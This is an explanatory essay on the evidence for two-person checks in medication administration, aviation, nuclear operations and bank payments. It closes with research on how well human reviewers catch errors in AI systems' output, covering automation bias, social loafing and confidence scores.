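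Where policy required a double-check, doing one made no measurable difference to the error rate. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of error ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher.

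Double-checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Checks were optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for about a quarter of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment. Nurses may have asked for help when they felt unsure, and they may pay more attention to a check made for a reason than to a routine one. The nurses who asked could also have been more careful in general, which the study cannot rule out because the researchers did not assign the checks.

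The study is good evidence that a mandatory primed check adds little, but it provides almost none about independent checks, because the observers saw only 43 of them. Patient Safety Solutions, a website on patient safety, objects that the hospital required double-checks for far too many medicines, which probably made the checks perfunctory. Even if so, the study still shows what happens when a hospital requires double-checks for most doses.

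*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes a 1992 experiment on three wards for elderly patients in Australia. Two of the wards switched between using one nurse and two halfway through the 46 weeks. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. This is close to the result of the 2026 simulation, where a second nurse reduced the share of missed errors by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. But error rates this low suggest that the trial recorded only a small part of the errors, and the researchers were unsure whether patients benefited. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 medicines.

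One hospital stopped requiring double-checks in its children's intensive-care unit. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the hospital's four earlier projects to make nurses follow the independent double-checking procedure more closely had not reduced medication errors. Westbrook reports that a study of 4,417 children over 40 months found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, though a small rise in rare, serious errors would be hard to detect in a group that size.

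### The dispute over the evidence

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checks, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The review concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Westbrook co-wrote it, so the review, the ward study and the 2026 trial did not come from separate groups.

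ISMP replied within weeks and interpreted the same studies differently. It counted both of the good studies that had measured errors as favourable to double-checking. These were the sepsis simulation and an observational study in Finland, which found that the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double-check. ISMP also argued that all seven studies comparing the two methods found fewer errors with double-checking.

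The two sides seem to disagree partly about how to count small differences. Seven results in the same direction are some evidence, even if some could be due to chance. But most of the seven studies were of poor or fair quality, and some relied on incident reports, which miss most errors. "Not enough evidence" was a fair summary in 2019, though researchers had not shown double-checks to be useless. The 2026 trial has since provided better evidence that independent checks help modestly, at least in a simulation.

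ISMP's claim that a second check can catch 95% of errors needs more caution, because it comes from two studies of staff checking medicines in pharmacies. Pharmacies often put the items to be checked in a separate area, as Alsulami and colleagues note, so the second person may see only the finished product. Other studies that ISMP lists found catch rates from 15% to 100%, depending on the error and the method. No bedside study supports 95% as a general rate.

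### The case for a few well-placed checks

ISMP recommends independent second checks only for a few high-risk tasks and medicines, and warns that too many make each one less effective. It says a barcode scanner is more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient, but a second nurse may be better at catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

Its reasoning about which errors a second person will catch matches the mathematics of difficulty. Some errors are random lapses, such as a slip in a calculation, which another person will rarely repeat. Others come from the surroundings, such as two drugs with confusingly similar labels. The second person sees the same labels, so even an independent check may fail, whereas changing the labels would help both people.

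Hospitals can also repeat one check several times while omitting another that they need. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it. Yet perhaps nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. One person checking the date would probably catch more errors than another person repeating the calculation.

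Second checkers can catch many more errors of a particular kind when they are told to look for them. Alsulami and colleagues describe a simulation in which ten nurses acted as second checkers for chemotherapy pumps, using either an old checklist or a new one with a specific instruction to check the patient's identity. The nurses caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new one. The new list made no significant difference to how many pump-programming errors they caught.

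Many hospital policies are vaguer than that. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. All required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where a second person can also deter theft. Only 63% said that checks must be independent, and 26% explained how to do an independent check or why independence mattered.

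A rough calculation shows why it matters which medicines get a second check. Halligan and colleagues cite error rates of 5.6% for medicines given by mouth and 35% for those given into a vein. Suppose a second nurse catches 11.4 more errors out of every 100, as in the 2026 trial, and each check takes 6.4 minutes, the average in the Sydney study. Each extra error caught would then take about 17 hours of nursing time for medicines given by mouth, and less than 3 hours for those given into a vein. Most of these errors would have done no harm, so preventing an injury would take much more time. The time per error caught would also rise if nurses did primed checks, as they nearly always did in Sydney, instead of independent ones.

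Westbrook argues that nurses could spend those hours noticing when a patient is getting worse, and that waiting for a second nurse delays pain relief and antibiotics. Nurses in her trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. This is a serious problem for ISMP's position, although requiring far fewer checks would leave more time for each.

Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to replace routine double-checks with single checks in six services at three English hospital trusts (*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*). Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be able to ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, without repeating the whole check together. The study will test whether the change is practical and whether the researchers can measure its effects, to prepare for a randomised trial on real wards.

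## Two-person rules in cockpits, nuclear work and payments

The second nurse in a hospital double-check is mostly looking for honest errors. Airlines, nuclear operators and banks also have people work in pairs, but they also guard against other dangers, such as a pilot fainting at the controls or a bank clerk trying to steal. An arrangement that protects against malice or incapacity may do little against error. Its value depends on what the second person can see, when they see it, and whether the action can go ahead without them.

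### Four designs

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads out checklists, confirms new settings and calls out anything abnormal, such as too high a speed on approach. Both pilots see the same instruments at the same time, so the monitoring pilot can object while there is still time to act, or take over the controls. Either pilot can also land the aircraft alone if the other falls ill.

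Crews sometimes skip the checks. In the airline observations that Merritt and Klinect analysed, the most common procedural errors involved checklists, followed closely by missed callouts and failures to cross-check settings. Most of these omissions were harmless. Procedural errors made up about half of all errors, but less than a quarter of those that led to a further error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state. That makes sense, because skipping a cross-check does harm only when a setting is wrong.

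Two-person control of nuclear weapons is mainly a defence against malice. In a US Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys at the same moment. One person cannot work all the switches, so either officer can stop that crew from launching by doing nothing. The officers do not see the reasons for the order. The US president can order a nuclear strike alone, so two-person control applies to the people who carry out the order but not to the president's decision.

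A second key also makes it more likely that a valid order will fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this tension in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The US military had to keep its weapons ready for use while never allowing an accidental detonation or unauthorised launch. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of being willing to launch without authority and a 1% chance of failing to carry out a valid order. If the officers act independently, requiring both cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch from 1% to 0.01% but raises the chance that a valid order fails from 1% to about 2%.

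Nuclear power plants use two kinds of check, mainly to guard against error. In concurrent verification, two workers stand at the equipment together and each identifies the right valve or switch before anyone touches it. One then acts while the other watches and can stop the action. Plants use this method when a wrong action could do immediate harm. In independent verification, the second worker arrives after the first has finished and determines the valve's position from the procedure and the equipment itself. This can't prevent an error, but it may allow workers to correct one before anyone needs the equipment. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, two valves that should have been open were closed, which kept backup cooling water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes. A separate check of the valves beforehand could have revealed the problem.

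Concurrent verification can prevent an error, but the second worker, having seen a colleague walk up to a valve, may assume it is the right one. Independent verification avoids that influence because the second worker checks separately afterward, which is too late to prevent the error.

In a bank, an employee called the maker enters a payment, and another called the checker approves it before the money leaves. The software does not let one person do both, which makes it harder for an employee to steal alone. But the checker often sees only what the maker has entered, and this influences the check unless the checker goes back to the original instruction.

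| Design | Main danger | What the second person sees | When | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pilot | Error and incapacity | The same instruments and the other pilot's actions | During the action | Can object or take the controls |
| Two-person control of nuclear weapons | Malice | The same order and the other officer's actions | Before and during the action | Can withhold a key |
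| Concurrent verification | Error | The equipment and the intended action | Before and during the action | Can halt the action |
| Independent verification | Error | The equipment as the first worker left it | After the action | Can only have it corrected |
| Checker of a payment | Fraud and error | The payment as the maker entered it | Before the money leaves | Can refuse approval |

### Three approvers with the same wrong belief

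Citibank required three people to approve large payments. In August 2020 it was managing a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and intended to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Because of how the bank's software worked, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then tried to keep the principal, the amount borrowed, inside the bank by sending it to an internal "wash account".

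According to the trial court's findings, staff had to change three settings in the software to keep the principal in the bank, but they changed only one. The contractor who entered the payment, the colleague who checked it and the Citibank manager who gave final approval all believed that changing one was enough. On 11 August the bank sent the lenders $893,944,008.52 of its own money, according to BTW Media, a news site that summarised the court record. Staff noticed the mistake the next day.

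The approvers' errors were completely dependent in Swain and Guttmann's sense, at least for this fault. If each approver had independently missed 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 would have got past all three. But all three misunderstood the settings in the same way, so a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

Asking a different question, how much money was about to leave the bank, could have exposed the error. The principal was more than 100 times the intended interest payment, so anyone who saw the total would have had good reason to stop. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not state the amount. Since the staff expected the interest to go out, the warning was consistent with their mistaken belief.

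The lenders should have been suspicious, because the payment cleared loans that were not due for another three years (Dickinson Law, *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million. A district court first ruled that they could keep it, because New York law sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. BTW Media reports that an appeals court overturned this ruling, finding that there were enough warning signs that the lenders should have made enquiries. Citibank settled with the ten lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

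### The missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. The warning included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A supervisor had started an unannounced drill, and the recorded message for it contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, concluded in its final report that the employee who sent the alert had failed to hear or understand that this was an exercise, and believed the threat was real (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*). The FCC also blamed a misunderstanding between two shift supervisors, which left the drill without enough supervision. Hawaii's emergency management agency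 had not required a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert.

In testimony to the US Senate, the FCC said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, since only the sender believed the attack was real. This is reasonable, though it assumes the second officer would have spoken up. Unlike the Citibank approvers, who shared a belief about the software, the officers in Hawaii disagreed. A rule requiring two people to agree would probably have revealed that disagreement before anyone sent the alert.

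Hawaii's agency afterwards required two people to approve both tests and live alerts, according to FCC testimony. In a real attack, waiting for the second approval would leave people less time to take shelter, and if the second officer is slow or absent, the warning may arrive too late. Sagan described the same tension in nuclear forces.

A second approver would have helped less once the alert had gone out. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes how the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to correct it through the alert system. Staff had realised the mistake quickly, but their checklist had no procedure for sending a correction. Requiring two people for the correction as well could have delayed it further. Perhaps a dangerous action should therefore be harder to start than to reverse.

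### Germanwings and the locked cockpit door

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain might have saved the aircraft, but he could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out.

Three days later the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, advised airlines to assess the risks of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) recommended having at least two authorised people there at all times, or equivalent protection. The advice was temporary because investigators had not yet established the causes of the crash. When a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually be the second person.

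EASA then asked the industry whether the advice worked, and received almost 3,800 replies, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, it also separately analysed 268 replies, from all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that had responded, but only a sample of the individual pilots, cabin crew and others. Of the 268, 81 considered the measures effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion.

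Respondents most often said that the arrangement made security worse. They also mentioned distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and unclear instructions about what the second person should do. Many preferred better medical and psychological assessment of pilots, changes to door procedures, or a toilet inside the cockpit. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) gives the survey's outcome as the reason for revising the advice, but warns that the replies may not represent the industry. Because the survey collected opinions, it is poor evidence of how much protection the arrangement gave.

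In July 2016 EASA let each airline decide whether it needed a second person in the cockpit. Its advice, reproduced by OPSGROUP (2016), an organisation for people who work in flight operations, was to consider psychological screening, staff turnover and support for pilots first. EASA said the second person's main task would be to open the door. OPSGROUP noted that airlines often taught flight attendants to do this in a five-minute exercise, which many forgot. Australia's regulator later relaxed its own rule and referred to EASA's decision, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

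The German airline Lufthansa dropped its two-person cockpit rule after concluding that the rule had not made flying safer. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted while alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville. The captain had gone to the toilet, and the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flew for ten minutes without a pilot in control, as Stambaugh (2025) reports in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable, although the co-pilot unintentionally operated some controls.

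Spanish investigators concluded that another authorised person could have recognised the emergency quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). The investigators sent EASA a safety recommendation.

On 18 May 2026 EASA again recommended having two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), EASA gives incapacity as the main reason and cites four serious events from the past fifteen years in which one pilot was alone. The Germanwings crash and a 2013 crash in Namibia were deliberate acts, while the co-pilot had fainted on the 2024 Lufthansa flight and fallen asleep on a 2012 Transavia flight. EASA says that experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, has not revealed new risks large enough to outweigh the benefit.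 The EU's wider response to Germanwings had focused on pilots' mental health and psychological fitness, which does little to prevent a sudden physical illness.

The recommendation is still not mandatory. An airline may keep another arrangement if it can show its national authority that it is equally safe. The recommendation does not cover aircraft with fewer than two cabin crew or without a spare cockpit seat.

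EASA advises the second person in the cockpit to operate the door, raise the alarm and recognise obvious incapacity, but to stay out of the pilot's seat and avoid touching the controls. A flight attendant in this role can therefore let the other pilot back in. If the remaining pilot is determined to crash, the attendant might deter the attempt or open the door in time, but the pilot can act without the attendant's agreement.

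### Presence without a veto

A second person's presence in the cockpit may give little protection against malice. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that in September 2026 the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe and planned to crash the aircraft into an airport terminal. Pavithran (2026) reports in *flydubai incident* that another pilot noticed the cockpit door opening and closing strangely, entered with an access code and saw the attack. That pilot, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed safely in Saudi Arabia. The investigation was still under way in October.

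During the attempted flydubai hijacking, two people were already in the cockpit, so the recommendation to have two there would have made no difference. The people who saved the aircraft were aboard partly by luck. The airline had added two pilots because a longer route might have taken the original crew past their permitted working hours, as The Jerusalem Post's *Why were there two extra pilots aboard during the attempted flydubai hijacking?* explains.

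Launching a missile requires two officers to agree, but airliners are deliberately designed so that one pilot can fly alone if the other faints. This also means that one malicious pilot can endanger the passengers. Aircraft designers could require both pilots to agree to certain actions, but then an unconscious pilot could block an action the other needed to take. Airlines therefore rely more on choosing and monitoring their crews. *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under scrutiny* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Eyal Hulata, Israel's former national security adviser, expected heavier screening of crew after the attack.

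A check against malice can work even when both people know exactly the same things, provided that neither can act alone and they do not conspire. To catch an error, the second person needs knowledge or evidence that the first did not have or did not use. The missile officers can prevent each other from launching without authority, but both will obey an authentic order that someone issued by mistake. Each of the Citibank approvers could have stopped the payment, but none of them saw a reason to.

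### Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, replied that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Redundancy means having a spare person or part that can do the job if another fails. Sagan described three ways it can backfire.

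A common cause can defeat several safeguards together. The Citibank approvers' shared belief was one such cause, and a guard who helps thieves is another, because that guard can defeat the other guards' work. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to help thieves, independently of the others. A group of five then has about a 4.9% chance of including at least one who is. If any guard can open the store alone, hiring four more makes an inside theft almost five times as likely.

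Sagan also warned of "social shirking", which is much the same as social loafing. The hospital trial that measured loafing among nurses gives this warning some experimental support, although checking medicines is very different from guarding a nuclear site.

His remaining concern was overcompensation. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks, for example by storing more dangerous material at a site because it now has more guards. If the added risk outweighs the added protection, the site becomes less safe than before, even if every guard does the job well.

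Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common causes. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but its results depend on its assumptions, so it does not establish how often real guards cause these problems.

Sagan's argument is strongest against simply adding people. A designer can reduce the first two problems by separating what those people know, when they act and what each can do alone. If opening the store in the example takes any two of the five guards, thieves need at least two willing helpers. The chance that at least two of the five would help is about 0.1%, compared with 1% for a single guard who can open it alone. This assumes that guards do not recruit one another, which rotating the pairs makes harder.

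Separating authority does not help when everyone involved lacks the same knowledge, as the Citibank payment shows. A bank could give one approver the original instruction and another the total about to leave the bank, without showing either of them the settings the maker chose. In a nuclear plant, a delay before the second worker's check keeps that worker from simply following the first. Clear and separate duties may also reduce shirking, because each person alone is responsible for one part of the check.

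Each kind of separation has a drawback. An approver may need the information they lack to spot a problem, and a delay can be dangerous in an emergency. Separation also does little about overcompensation, which depends on what managers do with the extra safety they believe they have. Sagan concluded in 1993 that nuclear forces had performed during the Cold War with "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed their remaining problems to the limits of organisations in general rather than to incompetence.

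### Few comparisons with a control group

Researchers have tested very few of these rules by comparing people who follow them with similar people who do not. Much of the support for them comes from accidents. An accident shows that one arrangement failed, but not how often the alternative would have failed.

Merritt and Klinect report that Continental Airlines trained all its pilots in managing threats and errors after an audit in 1996. By 2000, the number of approaches that did not meet its standards had fallen by 70%, and crews used checklists better. There was no comparison airline, so anything else that changed at Continental during those four years could have contributed to the improvement.

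The events that the two-person cockpit rule is meant to prevent are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. If events like the four on EASA's list happen about four times every fifteen years, a rule that halved the rate would lower the expected number to two. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be roughly a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in the next fifteen years. The experience in other countries that EASA cites can help show whether the rule causes trouble, but it is little evidence of how many crashes the rule prevents.

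Small jets could offer a better comparison, because pilots have flown some models both alone and in pairs. The US Federal Aviation Administration ended exemptions, effective 29 September 2026, that had allowed single-pilot flights in several Cessna Citation models (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). Its reasons included accident figures and rule violations at flight schools, according to *FAA verlangt bei etlichen Citation-Modellen wieder zwei Piloten im Cockpit*, an article on the German news site airliners.de. A difference in accident rates would still be hard to interpret, because pilots who fly alone may have different training and fly different kinds of trips.

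The lack of a measured benefit also matters for proposals to remove the second person. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework* requires such flights to be at least as safe as those with the current crew. To show this, a manufacturer has to estimate how many errors and emergencies the second pilot now handles, including those that never appear in an accident report.

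Researchers could use simulators to measure how well checks catch errors, as the hospital trials did. They could randomly assign control-room staff to concurrent or independent verification, plant faults and count how many each group catches. A bank could add fictitious wrong payments to the approval queue and compare approvers who see the maker's entries with approvers who work from the original instruction. A bank can test protection against a lone thief more easily, by having one employee try to send a payment without anyone else's approval. It is hard to measure how often two employees would agree to steal together.

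## When a person checks an AI system

Reviewing an AI system's output differs from approving a colleague's payment, where the reviewer is checking for ordinary human errors. Most of the AI system's output is right, it often comes with a fluent explanation, and the reviewer may see only what the system displays.

When errors are rare, a reviewer has little reason to look hard. If a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. Fluent wording may add to the problem, because people can take confident language as a sign of knowledge. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Even an attentive reviewer can miss errors if the display shows too little. Someone who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's record cannot tell that the summary leaves out an allergy.

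Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, where it produces two kinds of error.

### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They have stopped watching the instruments closely because the aid normally alerts them to problems, and they assume that no alert means no problem. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without looking at other information or after discounting information that contradicts it.

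In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right.

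The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The figures below are average numbers of correct responses, taken or calculated from Skitka's results.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

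Overall, the aid improved performance. Students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. The aid was wrong on 12% of events. If it had been wrong on about 20%, and students had relied on it just as much, the benefit would have disappeared.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. A general warning that an AI system can make mistakes may therefore do little, since these students already knew that their aid was imperfect.

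In a simulator study in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots who described their decisions afterwards sometimes "remembered" cues that had not been there. A reviewer's own account of a check is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer looked at.

### Two people watching the same automation

Adding a second human did not help in Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions.

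Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 crews and 48 individuals. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid missed and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, two people watching independently would both miss about 0.6 of them.

The experiment gave the co-pilot little chance to help. The co-pilot had to monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Real co-pilots also have other duties, but a reviewer with nothing else to do might catch more errors.

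Students who had learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events, perhaps because a missed event gives people nothing to verify.

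In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted how many checks each person made, which Skitka's crew experiment did not do. Their 36 participants worked in a chemical-plant simulation like those described earlier. People who believed they were solely responsible fully checked 112 of 144 automated diagnoses. Those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses checked about 85, an example of social loafing.

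Pairs covered 125 diagnoses, counting every one that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the study had so few pairs that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two people who each checked as much as those working alone, and who chose independently which diagnoses to check, would have covered about 137.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person.

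Adding a second person can bring no benefit if each person catches 25% fewer failures in a pair than alone. Suppose someone working alone catches 89% of failures, and each member of a pair catches 67%. If the two miss failures independently, together they catch 1 − 0.33², or 89%, the same as one person working alone.

Cymek also found that when people in pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. In a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, those who felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. The evidence is therefore stronger for individual feedback than for telling people that they are responsible.

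### When the AI is better than its reviewer

In most experiments on people and AI systems, one person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments of this and related kinds, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations of the scores.

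Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. An AI with 73% accuracy helped people classify birds and spot fake hotel reviews.

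| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference across the experiments.

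These experiments tested systems from before mid-2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. As AI systems improve, though, more tasks should come to resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages cannot be used to predict how any one workplace will fare.

### Doctors reviewing AI answers

Medicine has produced many of the recent controlled studies. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

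That is a clear gain over physicians working alone. The published counts also let us treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The AI was right 87.5% of the time and the physicians 82.6%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every AI answer. They reached the right answer in only 34% of the cases the AI got wrong, and a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it got right. Because the AI was right so often, that 10% amounted to more cases than the 34%.

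The result does not mean that physicians should leave the decision to the AI. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so the physicians had no information that the AI lacked. In a clinic, they could examine the patient or ask another question. Also, no one's health was at stake when the AI answered, and counting errors gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one.

The sources an AI cites are poor protection against its errors. When the physicians had answered correctly and the AI gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support the wrong one. They did so in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support it. The citations were not assigned at random, and misleading sources may go with harder questions, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

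*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

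Physicians who received AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose AI recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups used AI, so the trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

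Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

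Such experiments need many AI errors to measure how people respond to them, but a good system makes few. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed lung samples with a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. After AI assistance, accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations, and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

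*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Experts made 560 AI-assisted judgements of whether a tissue image contained more than 25% tumour cells. They reversed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and created 38. Under time pressure, they followed wrong advice about as often as without it, but their final estimates were further from the truth.

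*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that also compared doctors using AI with AI alone. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. Recent trials therefore show the same pattern as the older experiments, at least on written cases.

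### When a confidence score helps

Reviewers would do better if they knew which recommendations to doubt. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much an AI's confidence score could help. For a person who wants to be right as often as possible, the best rule is simple:

accept the AI's answer if P(the AI is right | its confidence) > P(your own answer is right)

A score helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 66% of the time, the person is right 53% of the time, and the person can always tell from the score which AI answers are right. They can accept those answers and use their own judgement for the rest. If they are also right 53% of the time on the questions the AI gets wrong, their overall accuracy will be 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53, or 84%.

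To test this, the researchers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answers. The second column below shows the probability that the AI gave a higher confidence score to a right answer than to a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| AI's accuracy | How well its score separated right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
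|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The less accurate AI in the last row helped people as much as the best of the others, and more than the three with less informative scores. An organisation that chose an AI system by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that helps its staff less.

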